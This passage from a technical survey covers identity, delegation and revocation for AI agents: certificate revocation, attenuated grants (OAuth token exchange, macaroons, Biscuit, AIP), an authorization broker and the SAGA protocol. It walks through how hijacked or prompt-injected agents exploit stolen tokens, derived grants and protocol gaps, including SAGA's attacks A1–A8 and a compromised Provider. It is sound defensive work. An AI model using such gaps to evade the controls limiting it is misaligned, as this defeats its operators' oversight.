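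|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Downloads a signed list of withdrawn credentials at intervals | Up to one interval | A receiver that cannot download the list has to refuse everyone or risk accepting a thief |
| Online check | Asks the issuer whether the credential is still valid | Almost no time, if the receiver asks at every request | Work stops, or becomes less safe, when the issuer is unavailable |
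| Event signal | Subscribes to notices and acts on them | Typically seconds | Only subscribers receive the notice |
| Expiry alone | Nothing beyond checking the date | Up to the remaining lifetime | The company cannot end access early |

OAuth standards let a program ask the authorization server to cancel a token, and let a receiving server check whether a token is still active. Kasselman and colleagues point to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for signaling events such as revocation. They make subscribing optional but require a subscriber that learns of a revocation to stop relying on cached tokens and earlier decisions.

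The company can choose a method for each action. The Payer makes few payments and cannot easily get the money back, so it could check online before each one and refuse to pay if the issuer does not answer. An attacker who blocks the network could then delay payments but not make one with a revoked certificate. Expiry alone may be enough for the Reader's routine page requests.

Revoking a certificate or letting it expire doesn't by itself close existing connections, because TLS checks certificates only during the handshake. A captured Reader that connects to the Planner at nine o'clock with a certificate that expires at ten may still be connected at noon. The Planner's code should limit how long connections last, and close a caller's connections when it learns that the company has revoked that caller's certificate.

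### Revoking a chain of sub-agents

Suppose the Planner starts a Reader, and the Reader starts a sub-agent to translate a page. If the company discovers that an attacker controlled the Planner, it also has to stop the other two, because the attacker may have written their instructions. With SPIRE, each agent has its own certificate from the issuer, so revoking the Planner's certificate does not affect the others. The company therefore needs a record of which agent started which. Kasselman and colleagues say that operators should be able to reconstruct the whole delegation chain, but Kurtz and Krawiecka note that agents often pass credentials down chains that nobody verifies cryptographically.

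If each parent signs its children's grants, the grants' lifetimes can add up. Suppose every grant lasts an hour and the company stops renewing the Planner's. Just before that grant expires, the attacker can use it to give a child a new one-hour grant, and the child can do the same for its own child. A chain of four agents could keep working for almost four hours, and an unlimited chain could continue indefinitely. If no grant may outlast the one it came from, all of them end within the first hour. The receiver can enforce this limit by comparing the expiry times in the chain. It can also check online whether the company has revoked any agent in the chain, which takes one query per level.

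This rule causes trouble for sub-agents that are meant to outlive their parent. The Planner might start a Reader to watch a supplier's price list for a month, then finish its own task before the month is over. If the Reader's grant ends with the Planner's, the watch stops, but otherwise the Reader may still be running after everyone has forgotten about it. The Reader could instead get its grants from a service that lasts as long as the watch and renew them every hour. The company can then stop the Reader by having that service refuse the next renewal.

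Whichever method the company uses, the revocation notice has to reach the services that the sub-agents call, because a hijacked or captured sub-agent may ignore an instruction to stop but cannot make the bank accept a revoked token.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the attack from at least August 8 to August 18. *salesloft oauth breach via drift ai* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a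 summary by the law firm MWE, Salesloft confirmed that the intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens.

The attackers used stolen tokens, and no public account suggests that anyone hijacked Drift's model. The attackers' addresses included rented cloud servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so the tokens seem to have worked from anywhere, as bearer tokens do. Bound tokens would have been useless to the attackers unless they had also stolen the private keys.

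The attackers also had refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens would therefore not have stopped them. They could have kept renewing their access until August 20, twelve days after the first known use, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

On August 28, investigators confirmed that the attackers had stolen tokens for Drift's email feature as well as those for its Salesforce connection, and had used the email tokens on August 9 to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The attackers had also searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data company Snowflake. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these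 credentials, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

The attack did not depend on Drift being an AI product, and any program that held tokens for hundreds of companies would have been just as valuable to the attackers. AI agents often need such tokens to be useful, so they are exposed to the same kind of theft.

### When the issuer is compromised

An attacker who controls the issuer can create a valid certificate for any agent, so revoking individual certificates achieves little. Vega says that compromising a certificate authority above SPIRE compromises the whole trust domain, and that write access to SPIRE's database is also dangerous. An attacker with that access could register their own program as the Payer, or add their own public key to the bundle, the set of issuer keys that agents trust. A company therefore has to protect the database as well as the signing key. SPIRE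 can keep the signing key in an external key service, but an attacker who controls the SPIRE server could still use that service to sign certificates.

By default, each SPIRE signing key lasts only 24 hours. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* describes a design in which frequent replacement means that "no individual key matters for long". This protects well against someone who copied a key last week. But an attacker who still controls the server also controls the next key, just as an attacker on the Reader's machine gets the Reader's next certificate.

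Once the company has removed the attacker from the server, it can replace the signing key in four steps, each with its own SPIRE command:

1. *Prepare* creates a new key and adds its public part to the bundle.
2. *Activate* makes the server sign with the new key.
3. *Taint* marks the old key as unsafe, so that the system replaces certificates that depend on it.
4. *Revoke* removes the old key from the bundle, and agents then reject everything it signed.

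If an administrator revokes the old key before the agents have new certificates, the agents can no longer connect to one another. In an emergency, the administrator has to choose between this outage and leaving the attacker's certificates valid a little longer.

Other companies have to learn of the change too. Under federation, a supplier keeps a copy of the company's bundle and checks for updates at intervals. The SPIFFE standard suggests a short interval, such as five minutes, when the publisher has not set one, but its worked example uses 28 days. A supplier that checked this rarely could keep trusting a stolen issuer key for up to four weeks, unless the key's certificate expired first. Segat lists the rapid spread of such changes as a requirement for any federation of agents.

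Separate trust domains limit the damage from a captured issuer because each domain has its own. SPIFFE advises using different domains for different locations, or for environments with different security practices, such as testing and production. In the running example, the company could put the Reader in one domain and the Planner, Payer and Mailer in another. An attacker who captured the Reader's issuer could then create any number of false Readers but not a false Planner.

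As with a supplier's issuer, the Payer must accept each issuer's key only for names in that issuer's domain. SPIFFE recommends against sharing a root key between domains, because a receiver that skips this check would accept identities from every domain that uses the key. The separation also fails if one administrator account manages both issuers, because an attacker who takes over that account controls both domains.

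## Passing limited authority from an agent to a sub-agent

When the Planner connects with a valid certificate, the Payer can confirm the Planner's identity, but not whether anyone in accounts wants a payment made today or how large it should be. The company could set a fixed rule allowing the Planner to order payments, but the rule would have to cover every payment the Planner might ever need. An attacker who captured the Planner could then order any of those payments at any time, and the records would not connect a payment to a person who wanted it.

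Unlike the certificate, a grant specifies what a particular party may do and within what limits. It is protected against alteration, and the agent presents it with its request.

### A payment of up to 500 euros

At 10:00 a clerk in accounts asks the Planner to deal with the month's invoices and grants it authority to have suppliers paid, up to 5,000 euros at a time, until 17:00. One invoice comes from a supplier called Alder, so the Planner grants the Payer authority to pay Alder up to 500 euros until 10:10. Narrowing a grant when passing it on, so that it can never widen, is called attenuation. An attacker who takes over the Payer at 10:05 has five minutes to pay Alder and can't pay anyone else without another grant.

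These limits hold only if something other than the Payer enforces them. Until now the Payer has held the credential for the bank account, so anyone who captured the Payer could take the credential and ignore the grant. The company therefore has to move the credential to a payment service, an ordinary program with no language model that pays only against a valid grant. Before each payment, the service runs a policy check to confirm that the grant is genuine, that nobody widened it as it was passed along, that the caller is its rightful holder, and that the payment is within its limits.

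### Asking the issuer for a narrower token

In OAuth, an agent can trade one token for another at the issuer. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693* (2020), define this as token exchange. The request contains a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf the agent is asking, and may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will act. With mutual TLS between the agents and the issuer, the example could run as follows:

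1. The clerk logs in and approves the task. The issuer gives the Planner a token with the clerk as its subject and the limits of 5,000 euros and five o'clock.
2. The Planner sends this token back to the issuer and asks for one limited to Alder, 500 euros and ten minutes. The issuer adds a field called `may_act`, which names the Payer as the only party allowed to use the new token in an exchange.
3. The Planner sends the narrower token to the Payer with the payment order.
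4. The Payer presents it to the issuer as the subject token, along with an actor token that identifies the Payer. The issuer checks the `may_act` field and returns a token for the payment service.

The contents of the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "scope": "pay:alder:max-500-eur",
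  "exp": 1796465400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/payer",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/planner" }
  }
}
```

The expiry time is in seconds since 1970 and corresponds to 10:10. The standard does not define what a scope means, so the issuer and the payment service have to agree on how to write "Alder, at most 500 euros". The `act` field identifies the party now acting, and a second `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. Each further hand-over adds a level of nesting, so the innermost name is the oldest.

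If the Payer had sent no actor token, the result would be what Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The resulting token would have the clerk as its subject and no `act` field, so the payment service could not tell the Payer from the clerk. A company that wants to know which agent made a payment has to require the actor token.

The nested names are weaker evidence than they appear. The standard requires the payment service to base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The issuer signs the token as a whole, but the individual hand-overs are not signed. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, argues that a compromised agent could combine tokens from different tasks and obtain a validly signed record of a hand-over that never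 happened. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways for an issuer to preserve and check the path of hand-overs.

The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. That depends on the issuer's rules, so a mistake in those rules could let the Payer turn a 500-euro token into a 5,000-euro one. The two tokens aren't linked after the new one is issued, so if the clerk cancels the original at 10:02, the Payer's token keeps working until 10:10 unless the issuer has its own way of passing the cancellation on.

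### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose holder can restrict the access it grants without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it for sharing access between cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. It is infeasible to compute a message's code without the key, or to recover the key from the code.

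The payment service picks a secret root key K and a random identifier. After the clerk's approval, it creates a macaroon with three restrictions, which the designers call caveats: c₁ is "operation = pay", c₂ is "amount ≤ 5,000" and c₃ is "time before 17:00". It computes a chain of codes in which each one serves as the key for the next:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)
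- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)

The Planner receives the identifier, the three caveats and only the last code, s₃, which is the macaroon's signature. To narrow the grant, it adds c₄ ("supplier = Alder"), c₅ ("amount ≤ 500") and c₆ ("time before 10:10"). It computes s₄ = HMAC(s₃, c₄), then s₅ and s₆ in the same way. It then sends the Payer the identifier, all six caveats and s₆.

To remove the ten-minute limit, the Payer would need s₅, the signature that matches the first five caveats, and computing s₅ from s₆ would mean reversing HMAC. Adding a caveat such as "amount ≤ 50,000" would not raise the spending limit, because the payment service requires every caveat to hold and "amount ≤ 500" is still there. The service checks a macaroon by recomputing the chain from K and comparing the result with the signature, then tests each caveat against the actual request.

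A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose the Planner wants a clerk to use an approval service to confirm the payment to Alder. The Planner picks a new random key r and adds two encrypted copies of it to the macaroon. One copy is encrypted together with the condition "the clerk has confirmed", and only the approval service can decrypt it. The other is encrypted with the macaroon's current signature, which the payment service can recompute. When the clerk confirms, the approval service makes a second macaroon with r as its root key, and the Payer presents both macaroons. The payment service decrypts its copy of r and uses it to check the second macaroon, so it doesn't need to have dealt with the approval service before.

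The weakness of the design is that checking a macaroon requires the root key, K, and anyone who has K can compute a valid signature for any list of caveats, including an empty one. This is harmless while the payment service is the only program with K, since an attacker who captured that service could make payments anyway. But if the company also gives K to the supplier database and the email gateway so that the same grants work there, an attacker who captures the email gateway can forge a grant for the payment service. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this as a clear disadvantage compared with public-key certificates. The company can give each service its own root key, but the Planner then needs a separate macaroon for each service.

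Shared secrets also make macaroons poor evidence. If Alder's payment ends in a dispute, the company cannot prove to an auditor that the Planner issued the grant, because the payment service could have computed the same codes itself.

### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit, an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, keeps offline narrowing but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer uses its private key to sign the first block, which contains the original rights. Any service that has the issuer's public key can check the token but can't create one.

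Each block also contains the public key for checking the next block, and the matching private key travels with the token. When the Planner narrows the grant, its code does the following:

1. It generates a new key pair.
2. It writes a block with the new limits and the new public key.
3. It signs this block with the private key that came with the token.
4. It sends the Payer the longer token and the new private key, and deletes the old private key.

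The Payer can add another block in the same way. It cannot remove the Planner's block, because the shortened token would need the private key that the Planner did not pass on. Biscuit's developers compare the result to a chain of certificates in a note copied on RustRepo.

The limits in a block are small logic queries that must succeed when the service evaluates the request, for example `check if amount($a), $a <= 500`. These queries can express more than a list of permitted operations, but the service has to run a query engine on text that a compromised agent may have written. Prakash therefore recommends having software generate the queries from a few fixed templates, and caps evaluation at 1,000 steps where developers may write their own queries.

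The temporary keys show that the blocks are in their original order but not who added each one, so a name in an ordinary block is only a claim by whoever held the token at the time. Each block does have its own revocation identifier, according to the library's documentation on Docs.rs. The company can add the identifier of the Planner's block to a revocation list at the payment service, which will then reject the Payer's token and any token derived from it. The clerk's original grant will still work.

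### Tying a grant to the Payer's key

Macaroons and ordinary OAuth tokens are both bearer tokens. Narrowing the Payer's grant limits what a thief can do with it, but unless the token is bound to the Payer's key, anyone who copies it can pay Alder during the ten minutes it is valid.

*RFC 8705* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) binds a token to the certificate the agent already uses for mutual TLS. When the Payer requests the token, the issuer takes the certificate from the connection and writes a hash of it into the token. The payment service also requires mutual TLS, and it hashes the caller's certificate. If the result doesn't match the hash in the token, the service must reject the request with error 401.

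This is why the Payer has to fetch its own token in step 4 of the exchange. If the Planner had requested it, the issuer would have tied the token to the Planner's certificate. The method also ties the token to one certificate, not to the agent's name. An agent that replaces its certificate every 30 minutes has about a one-in-three chance of replacing it during a ten-minute grant. If that happens, the Payer must keep the old certificate until it has used the token, or ask for a new token.

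In DPoP, described earlier, the agent signs a fresh proof for each request with a key that does not have to change when the certificate does. DPoP also works where a proxy ends the TLS connection. Fett and colleagues add that bound tokens stop a malicious service from forwarding a token it has received. Naming the audience in each token also prevents this, but they report that many operators find it too cumbersome.

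A caveat can give macaroons the same protection. Madden (2024) describes putting standard OAuth fields into macaroons as caveats, including the field that ties a token to a key, but warns that macaroons have no formal standard.

As with every use of the Payer's key, binding does not stop an attacker who controls its host.

### A broker that checks every tool call

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose audit of agent frameworks is discussed above, compared nine existing standards and found that none met all their requirements. They combined parts of these standards into an authorization broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools. In their design, even a fully hijacked model should be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave its agent.

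Each agent has a SPIFFE-style workload identity, and the initial grant starts from a person's login. When an agent hands over part of its task, a broker issues a short-lived token limited to that part and bound to the receiving agent's identity. Only the agent a token is bound to may pass on its authority. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the token's validity and restrictions, and the caller's identity without consulting a model. The broker records the chain of hand-overs in a tamper-evident log. Revoking a token also invalidates the tokens issued from it.

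The researchers wrote this in about 160 lines of Python, with HMAC signatures like those of macaroons. Because the broker both issues and checks the tokens, no other program needs the secret. They compared it with a simple system that gives one broad bearer token to every agent and lets the model decide which actions to allow. All four of their attack scenarios succeeded against the simple system and failed against the broker. They then made 11 direct attacks on the broker itself:

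- Five tried to create or alter a token: forging one from nothing, forging one with a guessed secret, removing a restriction, widening a restriction, and binding a stolen token to another agent.
- Three tried to use a token that should no longer work or belonged to someone else: a stolen one, an expired one, and one derived from a revoked token.
- Two abused the exchange, by asking for wider authority and by passing on a token that belonged to another agent.
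- One used a malformed restriction, to see whether the broker would refuse the request or ignore the restriction.

The broker resisted all 11 and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The token test is weak evidence that the cryptography is sound, since nobody expects to guess a valid HMAC signature in 200,000 attempts. It is better evidence that the code has no obvious error in reading damaged tokens.

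To measure reach, the researchers generated 2,000 random hand-overs in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 every time with the shared bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Those were exactly the actions in its task, so 1.5 is the average size of the generated tasks. A larger environment would widen the gap without making the broker any better, and Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the ratio than on the fact that reach no longer grows with the size of the environment.

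On a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and issuing a new token took about 5.4 microseconds, averaged over 200,000 calls of each kind. If a company ran the broker as a separate service, each call would also include a network delay, which would be far longer than either.

The experiment provides limited evidence about real agents because it used no live model and the researchers did not connect the broker to any agent framework. Real tool calls are also messier than pairs of tools and resources, and a company would have to translate each call correctly into such a pair before the broker could evaluate it. The researchers attacked their own design and have not released the code. Their measurements do not apply to the separate product their company sells.

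In one further test, as expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could use the victim's stolen token. The broker's protection against theft is therefore only as good as the process that issues identities and protects their keys. It also depends on agents having no other route to the tools. If the Payer can still reach the bank directly, the attacker can bypass the broker.

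### AIP's chain of blocks

Prakash's AIP, the identity protocol for short-lived sub-agents mentioned earlier, uses Biscuit for its longer delegation chains. The person or system that starts the task signs an initial block containing the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-overs (three by default). Each agent that passes the task on adds a block with its own name, the recipient's name, narrower limits and a written reason. Prakash specifies that the agent signs this block with its own key, which would provide evidence for the names in it.

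An agent may add a final block when it finishes, with a hash of the result and the cost. In the example, one token could then show that the clerk authorized the task, that the Planner gave part of it to the Payer, and what the Payer reported doing. The Payer's report is unverified unless the Planner or an outside party checks it and signs as well.

For a single hand-over, AIP also has a compact format, an ordinary signed token of 356 bytes. Its holder cannot narrow the authority it grants without requesting a new one. In the chained format, each additional block adds about 340 to 380 bytes. With five hand-overs, the token is under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it takes 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust.

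Prakash measured a tool call over HTTP between programs on the same machine, which took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. The compact format added 0.22 milliseconds and the chained format added 0.18. Like the 2.35 milliseconds in the earlier test with a real model, these figures leave out real network delays and heavy traffic, but they make it unlikely that checking signatures would noticeably slow an agent down.

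The security test consisted of six attacks, each attempted 100 times, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token without AIP's delegation rules stopped four of the six attacks: using a tool outside the grant, replaying an expired token, presenting a token signed with the wrong key, and altering a token. It did not stop an agent from handing the task on more often than allowed or from leaving the reason blank. Rejecting blank reasons adds only modest protection, because a dishonest agent can enter a false one, such as "paying an invoice". Since each attack ran against fixed rules, repeating it 100 times adds little evidence beyond the first attempt.

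The tests also did not cover an attacker who steals a valid token and uses it before it expires. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone does not prevent this and relies on the connection being protected. A company that adopted AIP would have to add the kind of binding described above.

AIP's per-token spending limit is also weaker than it sounds, because the software that checks the token does not add up what the agent has already spent. If the payment service only compared each request with the limit, the Payer could pay Alder 500 euros several times before 10:10. The service has to keep its own total for each grant, as it must with macaroons, Biscuit and OAuth.

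### What the grant has to restrict

The limits in a grant matter more than its format. If the Planner's grant to the Payer contained only "may use the payment tool", the Payer could send money to anyone, even if every signature were valid.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested this with nine cases based on a study of attacks on live agents. A design with delegation tokens in the style of AIP, but no rules about the contents of each tool call, blocked none of them. Content rules without a check of the user's identity blocked four, and Kodathala's own gateway, which combines content rules with an identity check, blocked all nine. Kodathala tested simplified versions of the competing designs instead of the originals, and notes that delegation protocols are meant to be used with a policy engine, so the result does not show that AIP fails at what it was designed to do.

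In a separate banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to recipients on a list. It blocked all seven harmful calls that two models attempted, which included payments, redirected transfers and password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A company can limit this drop by requiring a person to approve new recipients, as the approval caveat in the macaroon example does.

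For Alder, the grant should therefore name the supplier, and the payment service should take the account number from a record that the Reader cannot change, not from the Planner's order.

### Central issuing or offline narrowing

In token exchange and in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, a central service creates a new token at every hand-over. With macaroons, Biscuit and AIP's chained format, the holder narrows the token without contacting such a service. The table compares these methods using the example of the Planner handing a task to the Payer.

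| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the issuer be reachable? | Yes | No | No |
| Who prevents wider authority? | The issuer's rules | The chained codes | The chained signatures |
| Who can check the grant? | With signed tokens, any service that has the issuer's public key | Only a service with the root key | Any service that has the issuer's public key |
| Who can forge a grant? | Whoever controls the issuer | Whoever has the root key, including every service that checks | Whoever has the issuer's private key |
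| Does the issuer learn of the hand-over? | Yes | No | No |

Speed is a weak argument for offline narrowing because the wait for the issuer is usually short compared with the wait for the model, as it is when issuing certificates.

Independence from the issuer is a better argument. Offline narrowing keeps working when the issuer is down, and it lets an agent pass authority to another company's agent without the two companies' issuers first having to cooperate. The issuer also uses its key only at the start of a task, so the company can protect the key more strictly.

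The issuer has less control when agents derive grants themselves. If an attacker captures the Planner at 10:00, they can derive a thousand payment grants from the clerk's original one, and the issuer will have no record of them. Each grant is within the clerk's limits, but those allow payments of up to 5,000 euros each until 17:00. With token exchange, the attacker has to request every grant from the issuer, which can notice a thousand requests in a minute, refuse those for unusual suppliers, and stop issuing grants as soon as the company finds the break-in.

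Grants can be revoked even if they aren't issued centrally. The payment service can check a list of withdrawn identifiers before it pays, or the initial macaroon can contain a caveat that requires a fresh confirmation from a revocation service. An attacker who derives new grants from that macaroon can't remove the caveat, so all those grants stop working once the revocation service refuses to confirm. The caveat brings back the dependence on a central service, but only for actions whose grants contain it.

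The company could therefore use different methods for different agents. The Payer makes few payments, so a central exchange for each one adds little overhead and leaves a record. The Reader may start dozens of short-lived helpers to fetch public pages, and it can narrow its own grant for them without a central exchange.

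## A complete protocol for contact between agents: SAGA

A grant limits what an agent can do with the company's money or data, but not who may send that agent a message. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems, a protocol that controls contact between agents, from the registration of an agent's owner to the check on each request.

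SAGA relies on a central service, the Provider, which keeps a registry of people and their agents and enforces rules about who may contact whom. An agent gets permission from the Provider, then connects directly to the other agent over mutual TLS. Their messages, which can use A2A, do not pass through the Provider.

### Registering a person and an agent

To register the company's four agents, an administrator chooses a passphrase and an email address as an identifier, generates a signing key pair, and gets a certificate for the public key. The Provider uses an outside login service to confirm that a real person is registering, then stores the certificate and a hash of the passphrase.

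The administrator can now register the Payer, whose full name is `admin@company.example:payer`. It needs three kinds of key pair:

- A TLS key pair with a certificate, for mutual TLS.
- A long-term access-control key pair, which the Payer uses when it contacts other agents.
- A batch of one-time key pairs, which other agents use up when they contact the Payer.

The Payer keeps all the private keys. The administrator signs the Payer's name, network address and public keys, signs each one-time public key separately, and sends all of this to the Provider. The Provider checks that the name and address are unique and the signatures are valid. It then stores the record, signs it and returns the signature, which the Payer can later show to other agents as proof of registration.

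The administrator also submits a contact policy, a list of rules about who may contact the Payer:

```
{ "agents": "admin@company.example:planner", "budget": 15 },
{ "agents": "*@company.example:audit", "budget": 2 }
```

The asterisk stands for any user at the company. The budget is the number of one-time keys that a matching agent may collect. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. If none matches, the Provider refuses. This policy therefore excludes the Reader without naming it. To exclude a single agent that a broad rule would admit, the administrator adds a rule for that agent with a budget of −1.

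### From a one-time key to an access token

When the Planner first wants to order a payment, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The Planner connects to the Provider and names the Payer as the agent it wants to contact.
2. The Provider checks the Payer's policy and the Planner's remaining budget. It returns the Payer's record and one one-time public key, and reduces the budget by one.
3. The Planner checks the administrator's certificate and signatures, so it can detect a record that someone has altered.
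4. The Planner and the Payer open a mutual TLS connection.
5. The Planner sends its own record, the Provider's signature on that record, and the one-time key.
6. The Payer checks all three, and both agents compute a shared key.
7. The Payer creates an access token, encrypts it with the shared key and sends it to the Planner.
8. The Planner attaches the token to each request. The Payer checks that it issued the token to the Planner, that the token has not expired, and that the Planner has requests left.

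The two agents compute the shared key as in the TLS key exchange, but instead of each picking a new random secret, the Planner uses its long-term access-control key and the Payer uses the one-time key.

The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests (its quota), and the Planner's public access-control key, which makes this a bound token. In OAuth a central issuer creates tokens, but here the Payer creates its own and can set a different quota and lifetime for each caller.

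The Payer accepts an unused one-time key as evidence that the Provider approved the contact. However, the administrator's signature on that key covers only the key and the Payer's name, not the agent that collected it. A captured Planner could pass the key to the Reader, and nothing in the eight steps would stop the Reader from exchanging it for its own token. The Payer could prevent this by keeping a copy of its contact policy and checking the name in the caller's TLS certificate against it.

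### Eight attacks on the protocol

Syros and colleagues built eight adversarial agents, A1 to A8, and ran them against SAGA. In the table, the attacker controls the Reader and tries to reach another agent.

| | What the attacker tries | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Connecting without a valid certificate | The TLS handshake fails |
| A2 | Connecting with a certificate but no one-time key or token | The called agent ends the session |
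| A3 | Using a token that has expired or has no requests left | The called agent's token check |
| A4 | Presenting the Planner's record and the Provider's signature on it | The signature does not match the Reader's own details |
| A5 | Using a token that the Payer issued to the Planner | The token contains the Planner's key |
| A6 | Asking to contact an agent whose policy excludes the Reader | The Provider refuses to release a one-time key |
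| A7 | Registering copies of itself or new agents | Registration requires a verified person |
| A8 | Using its own valid token | Nothing, until the token expires or its quota runs out |

Syros and colleagues count all eight as mitigated, but SAGA only limits A8. The Payer's policy excludes the Reader, but the Planner's policy must admit it if the Reader opens connections to deliver its reports. A hijacked Reader then has a genuine certificate and token, and its requests differ from honest ones only in what they ask for or report. SAGA does not examine that content, and Syros and colleagues list defense against prompt injection as a non-goal.

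If the administrator discovers the attack, they can add a rule to the Planner's policy that stops the Provider from releasing more one-time keys to the Reader. But the Planner checks tokens without contacting the Provider, so the Reader's current token keeps working unless the administrator also tells the Planner to reject it.

The tests show that the implementation follows its rules, and a formal analysis provides stronger evidence for the cryptography. Syros and colleagues modeled the protocol in the automated tools Verifpal and ProVerif, with an attacker who can intercept and invent messages but cannot break the underlying cryptography. The analysis proves that agents authenticate correctly during registration and communication, and that their messages stay secret. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later design that shares two authors with SAGA, points out that SAGA has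 no formal security model for defining and enforcing policy. The proof therefore does not cover the quotas and contact rules that are supposed to contain a compromised agent.

### Choosing the request quota

A small quota gives an attacker fewer requests per token, but the caller has to visit the Provider more often. If R is the round-trip time to the Provider, t the time spent on cryptography for each token, m the number of requests and Q the quota, the total added time is:

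(R + t) × ⌈m / Q⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, because the caller needs a whole new token even for a single remaining request. Syros and colleagues measured a t of at most 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, each token costs 157 milliseconds, so 100 requests cost the following:

| Quota | Tokens needed | Total added time | Requests available to an attacker with a new token |
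|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 s | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.57 s | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.31 s | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 s | 100 |

Raising the quota from 10 to 50 saves about 1.3 seconds per hundred requests and gives an attacker with a new token up to 40 more requests after the administrator blocks the agent. Before the block, the attacker can also collect new tokens. With a budget of 15 one-time keys, the attacker can make up to 150 requests in total at a quota of 10 and 750 at a quota of 50, unless the administrator adds to the budget.

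The formula includes one round trip per token. This is accurate only if the caller keeps a connection to the Provider open, since a new TLS 1.3 connection normally takes two more round trips. The formula also leaves out the exchange in which the called agent issues the token.

The right quota depends on what one request can do. A quota of 10 would hinder an attacker who wants to copy a customer database, because that may take hundreds of requests. But an attacker who has taken control of the Planner can order a fraudulent payment with a single request. Even a quota of 1 would not prevent that, although it would limit the number of payments and add only 157 milliseconds to each.

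Quotas of this size add little to the time the language models take. The researchers timed three tasks with a quota of 10. One agent was in Asia, the other in Europe, and the Provider on the US west coast. The percentages below are calculated from the measured times.

| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Added by SAGA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.32% |
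| Compiling an expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.59% |
| Writing a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

The added time is the same for all three, about as long as one visit to the Provider, so the agents probably needed only one token per task. The percentage increase would be larger for short tasks. In the AIP test described earlier, a delegated task took 2.7 seconds, so the same 0.165 seconds would have added 6%.

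Token lifetime also determines how many agents one Provider can serve. Syros and colleagues report a capacity of about 270 million agents when they divide the registry among seven groups of servers. If each agent fetched one token a day, that would be 187,500 requests a minute, within the range of 100,000 to 200,000 that they measured for key operations. They therefore seem to assume that tokens last 24 hours. With five-minute tokens, the same servers could handle only about 940,000 agents.

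### An attacker inside the Provider

SAGA's designers assume that the Provider follows the protocol. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examine what happens if it does not. The last two authors also worked on SAGA. They divide the attacks into six categories:

- Preventing people or agents from registering.
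- Admitting users without verifying that they are real people, so that nobody can trace their agents.
- Stealing email addresses and login credentials.
- Discarding an owner's changes, such as the revocation of an agent, while confirming that they took effect.
- Giving one-time keys to agents that a policy excludes.
- Refusing keys to agents that a policy admits.

An attacker who controls both the Reader and the Provider can have the Provider give the Reader a one-time key for the Payer. If the Payer relies on the Provider to enforce its policy, it will issue the Reader a token. The Payer will still see the Reader's real name, because the Provider cannot forge the administrator's signature.

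This protection depends on a separate certificate authority. The SAGA protocol calls for an external one, but its implementation makes the authority part of the Provider. An attacker who controls both the Provider and the authority can forge a certificate for the administrator, sign false agent records with the matching key, and impersonate any agent.

Running several copies of the Provider does not automatically help. SAGA can use Raft, a method that keeps 2f + 1 copies consistent when up to f of them fail, but Raft assumes that a faulty copy stops working rather than sending false information. Laws and colleagues compare three ways to handle this second kind of failure, called a Byzantine fault.

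The most secure option is Byzantine agreement, in which the copies exchange votes before every change. Tolerating f captured copies takes 3f + 1 copies in total, so tolerating one takes four. This prevents every category of attack except data theft, which remains possible because each additional copy also holds the users' data. But throughput for the most common type of request falls to about 1% of SAGA's.

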